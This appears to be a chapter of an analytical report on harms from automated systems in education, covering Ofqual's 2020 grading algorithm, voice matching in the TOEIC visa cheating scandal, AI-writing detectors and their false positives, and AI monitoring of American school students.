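The first three steps calculate the share of a school's students who should get a particular grade or better, using the formula P = c + r(q − p). P is the new share, c is the share among the school's past students, q is the share predicted from national records for this year's students, p is the share predicted in the same way for the past students, and r is the proportion of students with GCSE records. In Ofqual's example, 6.7 per cent of a school's past students had an A*, q was 6.5 per cent, p was 5.2 per cent and r was 0.89. The new share was 6.7 + 0.89 × 1.3, or about 7.9 per cent. That is 2.8 students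 in a group of 35, so the top three got an A*.

### Why a school's best student could miss the top grade

Suppose 20 students take biology at a school where 60 took it over the previous three years and none got an A*. This year's students have similar GCSE results to the earlier ones, so the algorithm makes no adjustment.

| Grade | Past three years | Teachers' grades, 2020 | Model's grades, 2020 |
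|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 18 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 24 | 6 | 8 |
| D | 12 | 2 | 4 |

The top student's teacher proposed an A*, but she gets an A. Nine of her classmates also drop a grade.

Brilliant GCSE results would hardly have helped her, because they would have counted as only one-twentieth of the group's record. In Ofqual's illustrative national table, 36 per cent of students in the top tenth at GCSE went on to get an A*. Replacing an average student with one of these would have raised this school's expected share of A*s by less than 2 percentage points. The model required 2.5 points, or half a student in twenty, to award one. The last, national step might still have lifted her over the boundary, but only if the national total for biology had to be raised.

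Now suppose three students at the same school take music. Nine students took it over the previous three years, and again none got an A*. The teacher proposes an A* for one of the three, and the student receives it. Ofqual considered past results too unreliable a guide for such small numbers, so it used the teachers' proposed grades.

Ofqual decided which classes counted as small by taking the harmonic mean (an average that leans towards the smaller number) of the 2020 entries and the past entries. If the mean was below 5, students received their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the exam boards used only the model, and in between they blended the two. The mean is 4.5 for the music class and 30 for biology. At a school with steady numbers, a class of eight would have a mean of 12, which would give the teachers' grades a weight of 30 per cent, and in a class of ten or more they would have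 no weight.

### Whose grades fell

The model left 58.7 per cent of the teachers' A-level grades unchanged and raised about 2 per cent. It lowered 35.6 per cent by one grade and another 3.5 per cent, about 25,000 results, by two or more. Ofqual stressed that 96.4 per cent of results were within one grade of the teacher's, but a university place can depend on a single grade.

The exception for small classes helped some subjects far more than others. In Latin, 72 per cent of schools had classes small enough to keep the teachers' grades in full, compared with 8 per cent in psychology. The share of results at grade A or above exceeded the national prediction by 19.7 percentage points in Latin and by 0.5 in psychology. Ofqual could have marked down larger classes to compensate, but decided that this would be unfair. The exception therefore did not lower grades in larger classes, although students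 from small and larger classes could be competing for the same university places.

The exception also produced some odd combinations of grades, because further maths classes are often small but maths classes rarely are. Among students who took both subjects, 3.1 per cent did better in further maths than in maths, compared with 0.2 per cent in 2019.

Private schools gained most at the top grades:

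| Type of school | A or above, 2019 | A or above, 2020 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (private) | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Other (a mixed group) | 24.4% | 28.0% | +3.6 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy (state-funded, outside council control) | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

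The 4.7-point rise at private schools was unusual. Ofqual wrote that changes always vary by type of school, but the year before they had ranged only from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 0.8. Small classes are a likely reason, since private schools tend to have them and large colleges do not. Private schools had an advantage only at the higher grades. At grade C or above, they gained 2.3 points and comprehensives gained 2.5.

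The figures on students' backgrounds are harder to interpret. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) divides students into thirds by how deprived their neighbourhood was. Compared with the grades teachers had proposed, the model cut the share at C or above by 10.4 percentage points for the most deprived third and 8.3 for the least deprived. It cut the share at A or above by 10.4 points for the most deprived and 11.4 for the least. But teachers had proposed fewer of these top grades for the most deprived students, who lost a third of them, while the least deprived lost 29 per cent. Ofqual cautioned that teachers tend to overestimate disadvantaged students' grades more, so a larger cut may partly have corrected a larger overestimate.

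### What the equality analysis could detect

Ofqual tested for bias by comparing the gaps in grades between groups of students in 2020 with those in 2018 and 2019. For example, the gap between the most and least deprived thirds at grade C or above narrowed from 7.6 points in 2019 to 6.4 in 2020. Ofqual found "no evidence" that the process had introduced bias. Its later study, *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, looked at students whose calculated grades differed from their teachers' grades by three grades, evidently added up across all their subjects. It found that no group was substantially more likely to have such a gap.

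This is good evidence that the model did not widen existing gaps between groups. But a model designed to reproduce a school's past results can be expected to keep those gaps roughly as they were, whether or not they were fair. Group averages also can't reveal cases like the biology student in the example. Whatever her race or family income, the model graded her too low because she was better than anyone her school had taught recently.

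Ofqual's test of accuracy had a similar weakness. Ofqual used the model to predict the 2019 results, leaving out the smallest classes. In 51 of 55 subjects, the predictions for more than 90 per cent of students were within one grade of their real result. But Ofqual assumed in this test that the ranking of students was correct. In 2020 teachers had to compile the rankings from mock exams, classwork and their own impressions, so the real accuracy was probably lower.

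### How the grades were withdrawn

Students received the calculated grades on Thursday 13 August. The government resisted changing course for several days, according to Schools Week's *How exams survived one of their biggest tests*. On Monday 17 August Ofqual told the exam boards to give each A-level student the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, because the calculated grades "did not command public confidence". The reversal also benefited younger students awaiting GCSE results.

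Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, said he had realised over the weekend after results day that many grades might not be fair. But Schools Week's *DfE knew scale of result downgrades before 2020 exams fiasco* reported emails showing that one of his officials had asked Ofqual on 5 August for reassurance about "outliers", strong students at schools with weak past results, like the student in the biology example. The exam boards' joint council replied that such students were "firmly in the minds" of the boards, and the results still went out on 13 August.

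The Covid Inquiry, Britain's public investigation of the pandemic, later heard about an earlier warning to Williamson from Jon Coles, who runs a large group of schools. The education magazine Tes reported in October 2025 that Coles recalled telling Williamson that nobody could model the grades accurately and that trying would cause "serious unfairness" to hundreds of thousands of young people. As Coles remembered it, Williamson replied that Coles might be right but it was too late. Williamson told the inquiry he did not recall saying this. Schools Week's *Civil service boss Covid exams U-turn most awful governing ever* reported that Simon Case, then a senior official in Downing Street, was frustrated because the "same thing had happened in Scotland just before".

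A week after the reversal, government officials wrote their own account, which the inquiry published as the Cabinet Office's *Exam results 2020* (2025). They traced the trouble to Williamson's letter of 31 March, in which he told Ofqual to prioritise resisting grade inflation. Since teachers were likely to be generous, keeping to earlier years' results was bound to leave students feeling unfairly treated. The Cabinet Office also blamed the treatment of outliers, the benefit to private schools, and technical faults. An exam board had told officials of "bizarre and indefensible" results, such as a student with a D in maths and an A in further maths. The exception for small classes could easily produce such a pair of grades.

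Because the reversal meant that no student could end up below the teacher's grade, at least 37.7 per cent of final results were at A or above, compared with 25.2 per cent in 2019. It also brought back the problem the model was meant to solve, since students with cautious teachers could again lose out to those with generous ones. Schools Week's *Exams 2020: no evidence poorer pupils disadvantaged, concludes Ofqual* reported that the calculated grades would have followed the usual relationship between students' backgrounds and results more closely than the final grades did.

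### Was it AI?

By most technical definitions, the model was not AI, and people who call it AI use the term about as loosely as others use "safety". It did not learn from data as a neural network does. People chose the formula, and anyone with a spreadsheet and the exam records could have applied it.

The algorithm still belongs among these cases because it harmed students in a way that AI systems can too. It based individuals' grades on other people's records, and officials applied it to a whole country at once. A more sophisticated program trained on the same records could make the same mistake about the biology student. Opacity does not explain the harm, because the model was simple and Ofqual had published every step, though only on the day students got their grades. However, the case provides little evidence about faults specific to machine learning, such as decisions that even a system's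 makers cannot explain.

### "Fair", "accurate", "unethical" and "safe"

Most people used the word "fair" but disagreed about what it meant. Ofqual meant that a grade should represent the same standard whichever school a student attended. Williamson, explaining the reversal, asked whether the grades were "a proper and fair reflection of their efforts", which concerns each student's own work. The model could be fair in Ofqual's sense and still give individual students grades that didn't reflect their work.

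Ofqual's statistical chapters discuss accuracy, leniency and bias. Its equality analysis also uses "protected characteristics", the term in Britain's Equality Act for attributes such as sex and race. Because it framed the problem in these terms, Ofqual carefully checked national totals, average accuracy and gaps between groups. Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020) quotes Ofqual's defence on results day that there was "simply no evidence of systematic bias", but these checks would not have identified a student who was unusually good for her school.

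At least one critic spoke of ethics at the time. Rose Luckin, a professor of learner-centred design at University College London, wrote an article in Tes on the day of the reversal, headlined "Don't blame an algorithm - blame the people behind it". Its summary called the use of the algorithm "unethical and unjust". The criticism was specific, because it held people responsible for a particular decision.

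Luckin was less precise the following year in *Edtech's success depends on demystifying AI*, an article for Schools Week, where she used both labels together without defining "safe" or "ethical". She wanted a framework for the ethical use of AI that would make educational technology safe and prevent more "mutant algorithms". The nickname was also misleading, because "mutant" suggests a malfunction and the model had largely done what its designers intended. Crispin Weston, a reader, objected in a reply below the article that schools had no working AI at all, not even "any *unethical* AI".

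Luckin had co-founded the Institute for Ethical AI in Education, which Microsoft and other companies funded. The institute's *The Ethical Framework for AI in Education* aimed to let all learners benefit from AI while protecting them from its known risks. Luckin listed nine principles, including equity between groups of learners, privacy and human oversight, and advised schools to demand that suppliers help them meet these. This is reasonable advice for a school buying software, but it would not have helped in 2020, because schools had not bought Ofqual's model and head teachers could not refuse it. None of the principles, as the article lists them, gives students a way to challenge a result.

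The harm was mainly allocative, because university places depend on grades. Ofqual later acknowledged that many students may also have been distressed. The labels "AI ethics" and "AI safety" did not hide the harm in this case. Officials were discussing the students most at risk, whom they called "outliers", before results day, but the results were still released.

Public anger led to the remedy before any court had ruled on the model. It helped that the harm was easy to see, because hundreds of thousands of students received their grades on the same morning and many could compare them with what their teachers had expected.

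## Software that accused students of cheating

Ofqual's model gave some students lower grades than they deserved, but two other kinds of software have led officials and teachers to accuse students of cheating. The first matched voices in recordings of an English test that people took to get British visas. The second estimates whether a person or a chatbot wrote an essay.

### Matching voices in a visa test

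From April 2011 most applicants for British student visas had to pass an approved English test. One approved test was the TOEIC (Test of English for International Communication), which the American non-profit Educational Testing Service (ETS) offered through private test centres. In February 2014 the BBC programme Panorama showed organised cheating at two of the centres. Hired stand-ins, known as proxies, took the speaking test for the candidates, and invigilators read out the answers to multiple-choice papers.

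The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, asked ETS to look for other proxies. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019), a report by Parliament's spending watchdog, describes the method:

1. Software compared the recordings of speaking tests and flagged those in which the same voice seemed to appear under different names.
2. Two trained listeners independently checked each flagged recording and rejected the match if they had any doubt.
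3. ETS looked at the pattern of results at each test centre and changed some verdicts to fit it.

The software flagged 58,464 of the 66,471 tests taken in Britain and abroad, or 88 per cent. The listeners confirmed 58 per cent of those matches. ETS then sorted the British tests into three groups:

| ETS's verdict | British tests | Share | What it meant | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 33,663 | 58% | ETS saw clear evidence of a proxy | The Home Office cancelled the person's visa if it could identify them |
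| Questionable | 22,476 | 39% | The evidence was weaker, or the test centre had many invalid results | The person had to retake a test and attend an interview to extend a visa |
| Released | 2,222 | 4% | ETS accepted the result | Nothing |

ETS therefore cleared fewer than one test in twenty. An honest candidate could end up in the "questionable" group just because they had picked a test centre where many others cheated.

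Even a perfect match would prove only that one voice appeared in several recordings, not that the test centre had attached each recording to the right name or that the candidate knew about the proxy. These gaps mattered a great deal when students later tried to clear their names.

### How good was the evidence?

The National Audit Office concluded that cheating had occurred on a large scale. About 92 per cent of the invalid speaking tests had scores at the level of a fluent speaker, compared with 28 per cent of the tests that ETS cleared. Courts had also convicted 25 people for organising the fraud.

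It was much less satisfied with how the Home Office had decided who was guilty. ETS had never used voice recognition on the TOEIC before. It ran no pilot and had no control group, such as recordings from candidates known to be honest. In 2014 the Home Office sent five civil servants with no expertise in the method to America to learn about it and listen to a few recordings. The Home Office then cancelled visas for two years before it asked an expert how reliable the matches were.

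Two experts eventually produced very different estimates. In 2015 one, working for the National Union of Students, suggested that the software might misjudge 1 to 20 per cent of recordings and the listeners up to 30 per cent, so as many as 2,000 people could have been wrongly accused. Multiplying the two highest error rates gives 6 per cent, and 6 per cent of 33,663 is 2,020, which is close to that figure.

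In 2016 the Home Office's own expert started from the 2 per cent error rate that ETS had found in a pilot with a similar test. He reasoned that the listeners must have removed most of the mistakes, because they had rejected 42 per cent of the matches. He estimated that well below 1 per cent of those accused, or fewer than about 350 people, were innocent.

Both estimates assume that the listeners would catch many of the software's errors, but voices similar enough for the software to match wrongly might also sound the same to a listener. The 42 per cent is also hard to reconcile with a 2 per cent error rate. Either the listeners rejected thousands of correct matches out of caution, as the Home Office's expert supposed, or the software made far more mistakes on the TOEIC than in the pilot. Neither expert could settle this, because neither knew which software ETS had used or had heard more than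 a small number of recordings.

The National Audit Office found oddities that the Home Office had not investigated. In 100 of the invalid speaking tests, the supposed professional proxy had scored too low to study in Britain. ETS's data listed some 6,000 people as British nationals, who would not have needed the test for a visa. One student received a letter saying that he had taken the test in Leicester, although his bank records put him in London that day. Officials told him the records proved nothing, because he could still have sent a proxy.

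The Home Office replied that it had analysed ETS's data as far as possible and that, based on its expert's report, a significant number of wrongful accusations was unlikely. But it had used the data to look for patterns of fraud, and the auditors saw no evidence that it had also looked for people who had been wrongly accused.

Selwyn gives the example of voice recognition that wrongly flags people with non-native accents for cheating in language tests. He is probably referring to this case, and if so, he describes the fault inaccurately. The software searched for the same voice under several names, and neither the auditors nor the courts reported that accents had caused its mistakes.

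### What happened to the students

In more than 40,000 cases, the Home Office cancelled or refused permission to stay, according to the High Court's *Hossain & Ors v The Home Office* (2026). By March 2019, at least 11,000 people who had taken the TOEIC had left Britain, about 2,500 of them by force, though some may have left for other reasons. The Home Office also closed colleges, so students who had never taken the test had to find somewhere else to study.

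Mosaraf Hossain, from Bangladesh, took the test in 2012 but never used it to apply for a visa, because his university set its own English tests. Glyndwr University still removed him from his degree course in September 2014 after the Home Office told it he had cheated. For several years, he had no right to work or rent a home. He could not visit his wife in Bangladesh until late 2019. She died of covid-19 in 2021.

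Naveed Khan, from Pakistan, lost his permission to stay in 2014 and had to return to Pakistan to appeal. His family there shunned him as a cheat, and his marriage broke down. In 2019 a tribunal judge heard him by video link and found that he had taken his own test. He has since been approved for British citizenship. Ashiqur Rahman, also from Bangladesh, spent more than five years without the right to work and became destitute before he won his appeal in 2019. Psychiatrists have diagnosed all three men with serious mental illness.

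All three accepted that the voice on the recording ETS supplied was not theirs. Better voice matching would not have helped them, because they disputed how someone else's voice came to be filed under their names. One possible explanation was a "hidden room", where proxies took the test at the same time as the real candidates and the centre submitted only the proxies' answers. The judge in Khan's case thought this could explain how Khan had taken the test honestly on a day when most people at his centre had not.

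### Twelve years of appeals

Many students had no simple way to appeal. Some could appeal only from abroad until the Court of Appeal ruled in December 2017 that this was not an effective remedy. By March 2019, people with invalid or questionable results had won 3,714 appeals at the first level of tribunal, and the Home Office had won 5,563.

The 40 per cent success rate does not show how many people were innocent. Many won on human rights grounds, for example because they had a British child, and the Home Office's *Educational Testing Service (ETS) casework instructions* (2026) still remind staff that a successful appeal is not always about the cheating allegation. The Home Office analysed the reasons for only its first 385 defeats. Judges had found the person innocent in 17 per cent of them and the cheating unproven in another 57 per cent.

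Senior judges became more confident in the evidence over time. In 2016 the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from the lower tribunal, found "multiple frailties" in the Home Office's case and ruled that it was only just strong enough to require an answer from the accused. In 2022 the same tribunal called the evidence "amply sufficient" unless the student could produce something credible against it. It found no proper basis for putting the false positive rate above 3 per cent. If that means 3 per cent of the invalid verdicts, about 1,000 tests were wrongly judged invalid. In 2024 the tribunal dismissed much of the evidence about innocent victims of hidden rooms as speculation.

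Those rulings made it harder for the remaining students to win. The Home Office also tried to use the rulings against Hossain, Khan and Rahman, who had already won and were suing it for damages. They argued, among other things, that the Home Office had relied on personal data it should have known were unreliable. In its defence, the Home Office again accused all three of fraud.

On 10 June 2026 the High Court ruled that the Home Office could not do this to Khan or Rahman, because a tribunal had decided in their favour and it had chosen not to appeal. The Home Office had produced much lower scores from a test Khan had taken shortly before the disputed one. The judge agreed that the scores were relevant but refused to reopen the question, because officials had had access to them all along.

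Hossain was less fortunate. The day before his tribunal hearing in 2019, the Home Office granted him permission to stay, which ended the case. He went to the hearing anyway, hoping the tribunal would clear his name, but it no longer had the power to decide. Because there was no ruling in his favour, the Home Office may still argue that he cheated.

*No second bite of the cherry for Home Office*, published by Garden Court Chambers, the barristers' chambers that represented the men, says this was the first time the High Court had required civil courts to respect an immigration tribunal's findings in this way. The judgment awarded no damages. Of 23 such claims brought by one law firm, 13 had settled by then, and another firm had issued or was preparing nine more. There is still no general compensation scheme. The PIE News' *TOEIC scandal* (2024) reported that the Home Office had rejected one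 as "too soon" ten years after the first accusations.

### How detectors use predictability

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, created a different problem for teachers, who could no longer assume that a student had written a fluent essay. Several companies now sell software that estimates whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Many early detectors relied on how predictable the wording was.

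A language model gives every possible next word a probability. After "She poured herself a cup of", the word "tea" is very likely and "gravel" is not. To test an essay, a detector runs such a model over it and records how probable the model found each word that the writer chose. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, give the usual formula:

H = −(1/N) × Σ log P(word i | all the words before it)

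N is the number of words (strictly tokens, which can be parts of words), and H is the average surprise per word. Perplexity, the measure most people quote, is the exponential of H. Suppose a model gave three words in a row the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. In base 2, the surprises are 1, 2 and 3, so H is 2 and the perplexity is 2², or 4. On average, the writer was as hard to predict as someone picking among four equally likely words.

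Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so their writing usually has low perplexity. Writing by people working in a second language can have low perplexity too. A student who knows "important" but not "pivotal" or "momentous" will write "important" every time, which is easy for a language model to predict. Some detectors also measure burstiness, which is how much perplexity varies from one part of a text to another. Simple, regular sentences lower burstiness as well.

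### The 2023 study of test essays

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese education forum and, for comparison, 88 essays by American pupils aged about 13 or 14. The TOEFL is an English test for people who want to study abroad. Humans wrote all the essays, so a detector was wrong whenever it flagged one as AI-generated.

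The detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 per cent of the TOEFL essays and 5 per cent of the American ones. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and 89 were flagged by at least one.

Two small sets of essays by different people can differ in many ways besides the writers' first language, including topic and age. Liang and colleagues therefore asked ChatGPT to give the TOEFL essays the vocabulary of a native speaker. The average false positive rate dropped to 12 per cent. This is good evidence that plain wording caused the false positives, because the detectors flagged fewer essays after a chatbot had worked on them. Liang and colleagues also had ChatGPT simplify the American essays, and the detectors then flagged 57 per cent. That result is harder to interpret, since a chatbot really had rewritten those essays.

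The study strongly influenced how people think about detectors, but it describes software from early 2023. Most of the seven detectors were built on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) recounts the reply from Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection to universities. Turnitin said its own product made significantly more mistakes about non-native writers only in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum.

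### Does the bias persist?

Studies of leading commercial detectors have found much lower error rates. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three detectors, as available in June 2026, on 495 passages that well-known authors had published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, while Originality.ai flagged 19 (4 per cent), 16 of them fiction.

Pangram goes further and claims only one false positive in 10,000 in its *Myths and Misconceptions about AI Detection*. A test of 495 passages is too small to confirm that. A detector with a true rate of one in 500 would have a better than one-in-three chance of producing no false positives in that test. Professional authors are also the least likely to write like a nervous student working in a second language.

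The best evidence on that question comes from Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*. They ran GPTZero on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy between 2020 and 2025. In the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect, GPTZero flagged virtually no one. They found no evidence that it made more mistakes about international applicants or those who had to take an English test. According to Epoch AI, GPTZero still uses perplexity and burstiness, so a detector can evidently use predictability without repeating the failure of 2023.

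There are two reasons for caution. Applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write better English than many students do, and Isley and colleagues counted an essay only if GPTZero classified it as mainly machine-written with high confidence. A teacher who acts on weaker signals will make more mistakes.

A difference in accusation rates does not by itself show that a detector is biased. In the same study, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69 per cent of international applicants and 39 per cent of Americans in 2025. This gap is more likely to reflect a difference in how much the two groups used AI than bias in the detector, because GPTZero had flagged almost nobody in either group before ChatGPT was released.

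The bias may not arise in every language. Al Ali and colleagues compared 450 essays by people learning Czech with 450 by Czech schoolchildren and found that the learners' writing was *less* predictable. A small vocabulary makes writing easier to predict, but grammatical errors make it harder, and Czech has so many word endings to get wrong that the errors had the larger effect. The three kinds of detector they tested showed no systematic bias against the learners, but the simplest was still inaccurate, wrongly flagging 80 per cent of thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT.

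Some free detectors still mistake much human writing for AI output. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a brief from an economics institute at the University of Chicago, reports that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78 per cent of human text, while Pangram made almost no errors. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT, and found false positive rates from 0 to 100 per cent. A detector that flags everything is useless rather than biased, but a teacher who relies on it may still accuse an honest student of cheating.

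Park and colleagues also compared each manuscript with a version that a professional editor had corrected. One of the three researchers works for the editing company that supplied the documents. Editing reduced one detector's false positive rate from 17 to 8 per cent and raised another's from 25 to 32 per cent. A student who pays for help with English could therefore be more or less likely to be accused, depending on which detector the teacher uses.

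Many students now use chatbots to correct their grammar, and it is not obvious whether detection software is wrong to flag the result. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on abstracts of academic papers. Neither flagged any originals from 2013 to 2015. After an AI system had lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64 per cent and GPTZero 38 per cent. A university that bans all use of AI might consider those flags correct, but a student who wrote every argument and asked a chatbot to fix the articles and prepositions would probably disagree. When software disguised AI-written text to look human, more than 96 per cent of it escaped detection, so a student who cheated this way would be less likely to be flagged than one who only wanted better grammar.

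### Why a small error rate can produce many false accusations

A detector's false positive rate is the share of innocent students it flags. The likelihood that a flagged student cheated also depends on how many students cheat and how many of them the detector catches.

Suppose that a university checks 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100 and students wrote 900, and the detector flags 80 of the AI essays. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it also flags 9 of the students' own essays, so the university makes 89 accusations and about 10 per cent of them are false. With a rate of 10 per cent, it wrongly flags 90, and about 53 per cent of the 170 accusations are false, even though the detector clears nine in ten honest students.

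The share of accusations that are false falls as cheating becomes more common. The Upper Tribunal used similar reasoning about the TOEIC in 2022, when it held that an accusation against one person became more plausible because thousands of others had cheated. This is statistically sound, but it means that an honest candidate at a corrupt test centre had to overcome suspicion created by other people's cheating.

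### A student at Central Methodist University

Bloomberg Businessweek's *Do AI Detectors Work?* describes how Moira Olmsted received a zero for a written assignment in 2023 while studying online at Central Methodist University in Missouri. Her teacher told her that a detector had flagged the work as likely AI-generated. Olmsted, who is autistic, explained that she writes in a formulaic way. The university changed her grade, but her teacher warned her that another flag would be treated as plagiarism.

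The warning made little sense because, if her style had caused the first flag, it could easily cause a second, and she could avoid one only by writing less like herself. There is little systematic evidence on whether detectors misclassify autistic people's writing more often. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* describes the existing evidence as anecdotal.

It also points out a basic difference between AI detection and older plagiarism software. A plagiarism checker shows the passage a student allegedly copied, so anyone can compare it with the student's work. An AI detector gives a verdict and a score, with no original to compare. Olmsted could only deny the accusation and describe how she writes, much as the TOEIC students could only insist that they had been in the room.

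Getting rid of detectors would not remove the risk. Isley and colleagues asked admissions officers to judge whether a person or AI had written each essay in a set, half of which were likely AI-written. Given one essay of each kind, the officers would have picked out the AI-written one about 70 per cent of the time. They gave lower marks to essays they suspected, nearly a third of which were human-written, according to GPTZero. The programme had banned AI but did not use detectors to enforce the ban, so an applicant could lose marks without ever being told they were suspected. After seeing the results, the programme overhauled its admissions process.

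### "Deception" and "academic integrity"

Officials in the TOEIC case spoke of fraud, deception and abuse of the visa system. The campaign group Migrant Voice, which had worked with the students since 2017, called the case a government failure in its *National Audit Office report* (2019). The students' lawyers used data protection and human rights law. Hardly anyone treated the case as a matter of AI ethics or AI safety.

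The word "deception" influenced what the Home Office checked. It examined test centres for suspicious patterns of marks and counted how many people had cheated, but it did not track how many it had accused wrongly. A label such as "AI ethics", or ordinary caution about new evidence, might have prompted someone to ask for an error rate before the Home Office cancelled the first visa. The Home Office had legal advice that it could act without an expert.

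AI detectors are usually discussed under the label "academic integrity", meaning honesty in study and research. The label covers students' obligations but not what they can expect from the software. People have still measured false accusations. Companies advertise their false positive rates, and researchers have called the harm bias since 2023. Liang and colleagues also called for a discussion of the "ethical implications" of detectors, after counting the errors and identifying who was harmed.

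In Selwyn's terms, a detector that makes more mistakes about second-language writers causes quality-of-service harm, which becomes allocative when a student loses a grade or a place. Measuring that harm seems to have helped a little. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that OpenAI had held back its own detector partly because it might disadvantage groups such as people who speak English as a second language. This somewhat supports the idea that naming a harm changes how people respond to it, although commercial detectors may have improved mainly because customers wanted fewer mistakes.

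Better software and better names for these harms did little to help students who had already been accused. Olmsted got her grade back by arguing with her teacher. The TOEIC students who cleared their names did so before judges, one at a time, and some innocent students had presumably left the country long before they could try.

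## School monitoring and gun detection sold as safety

Many American schools use AI programs that they and the companies selling them present as safety tools. Some programs read what students write and look for signs of self-harm or violence, and others look for guns in camera footage. In two of the best-documented cases involving these programs, police jailed a girl over a joke in one and pointed guns at a boy holding a bag of crisps in the other.

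### How monitoring software works

Bryan and Lurye (2025), in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, an investigation for The Seattle Times and the Associated Press (AP), describe the methods of Gaggle, a company that monitors about 6 million students in roughly 1,500 American school districts:

1. An algorithm scans what students write or search for on a school laptop at any hour, and on their own devices whenever they log in to a school account.
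2. When it finds possible signs of bullying, self-harm, suicide or violence, it sends a screenshot to Gaggle's employees.
3. If the employees think the problem might be serious, they alert the school. If the danger seems imminent, they phone.
4. In rare cases where nobody at the school answers, they may ask the police to check on the student.

In Lawrence, Kansas, the words that could set off a Gaggle alert included "suicide", "bomb" and "gun", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* (2025). The software also scanned pictures, videos and attachments.

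Once an alert reaches the school, staff usually decide whether to call the police, but since 2023 Tennessee has required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately.

### What sets off the alerts

In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle's monitoring software issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students, about a tenth of the district's enrolment, in the year to October 2024. It flagged over 1,000 documents for possible suicide risk and almost 800 for possible threats of violence. Bryan and Lurye found that many of these alerts were serious. Others concerned an essay on the importance of consent, a silly chat between friends, and a short story with a mildly violent scene, whose author had to explain herself to the principal.

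The figures from Lawrence are more useful because officials there recorded their judgment of each alert. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), a later AP investigation, reports that Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. Officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 triggered by homework. One student triggered an alert by editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

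Gaggle's employees are supposed to remove obvious mistakes before an alert reaches a school, so these errors remained after human review. The two-thirds figure is a share of alerts, not a false positive rate. Companies rarely publish their error rates, and the AP could calculate this figure only because it had requested the district's records.

### Students arrested, hospitalised and exposed

In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with friends through her school email account. They had teased her about her tanned skin and called her Mexican, though she is not. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle's monitoring software flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers strip-searched her and kept her parents from speaking to her until the next day. A court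 ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

Her mother blamed technology that picks out words and ignores context. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, blamed the school system and said his company's product is meant to help adults step in before police are needed. Patterson has a point, since the software had found a sentence worth reading and people then decided how to respond. But a company that sends alerts to schools in a state with a strict reporting law can expect some alerts to lead to arrests.

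Alerts can also lead to compulsory psychiatric care. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of those students may have been in danger, but a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told the AP that many children remember involuntary examinations as traumatic.

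Reporters in the Vancouver investigation also discovered by accident that monitoring could expose students' private writing. When they asked what Gaggle flagged, the district sent them links to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents with no password protection. Students had written about depression, addiction and eating disorders. The documents may have revealed to school officials that at least six students were gay or transgender. Gaggle has since changed its system so that people need an account to open screenshots of flagged writing that are more than 72 hours old. It leaves newer ones open so that staff who receive an alert at night can respond quickly.

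Some harm leaves no record, so counts of false alarms miss it. After Zoe Reiland, a student in Oklahoma, learned about Gaggle, she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her periods.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a non-profit, has surveyed schools about monitoring for several years. For the newest edition, *Hand in hand*, it questioned 1,030 students, 1,018 parents and 806 teachers in the summer of 2025, and concluded that monitoring was still ubiquitous and still harming students. In an earlier edition, 88 per cent of teachers said their school monitored what students did online, but only 45 per cent of parents knew that their child's school did so.

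In other CDT research reported by LAist, 53 per cent of special education teachers, and 46 per cent of teachers in schools that receive federal money for poor pupils, said that schools shared data with the police after hours. Students with disabilities and LGBTQ students were more likely to report discipline resulting from monitoring. The surveys are good evidence that these practices are common, but not of how many students they affect, because several teachers may be describing the same incident.

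### Does monitoring save lives?

Many people who work with students believe monitoring software helps keep them safe. A counsellor in Vancouver told Bryan and Lurye that Gaggle was good at catching suicide risk and self-harm, and that families often had no idea their child was struggling. Another counsellor valued even the milder alerts as a chance to meet students she didn't know. Near Seattle, a middle-school student who may have been trafficked typed messages knowing that Gaggle would pass them to staff. A former superintendent described this as a way of asking for help. Officials in Lawrence say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

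These accounts show that some students got help they might otherwise have missed, but not whether fewer students die. A 2023 study by RAND, a research organisation, found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks, and Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that monitoring measurably reduces suicide or violence. School officials told them they did not track how well the monitoring worked.

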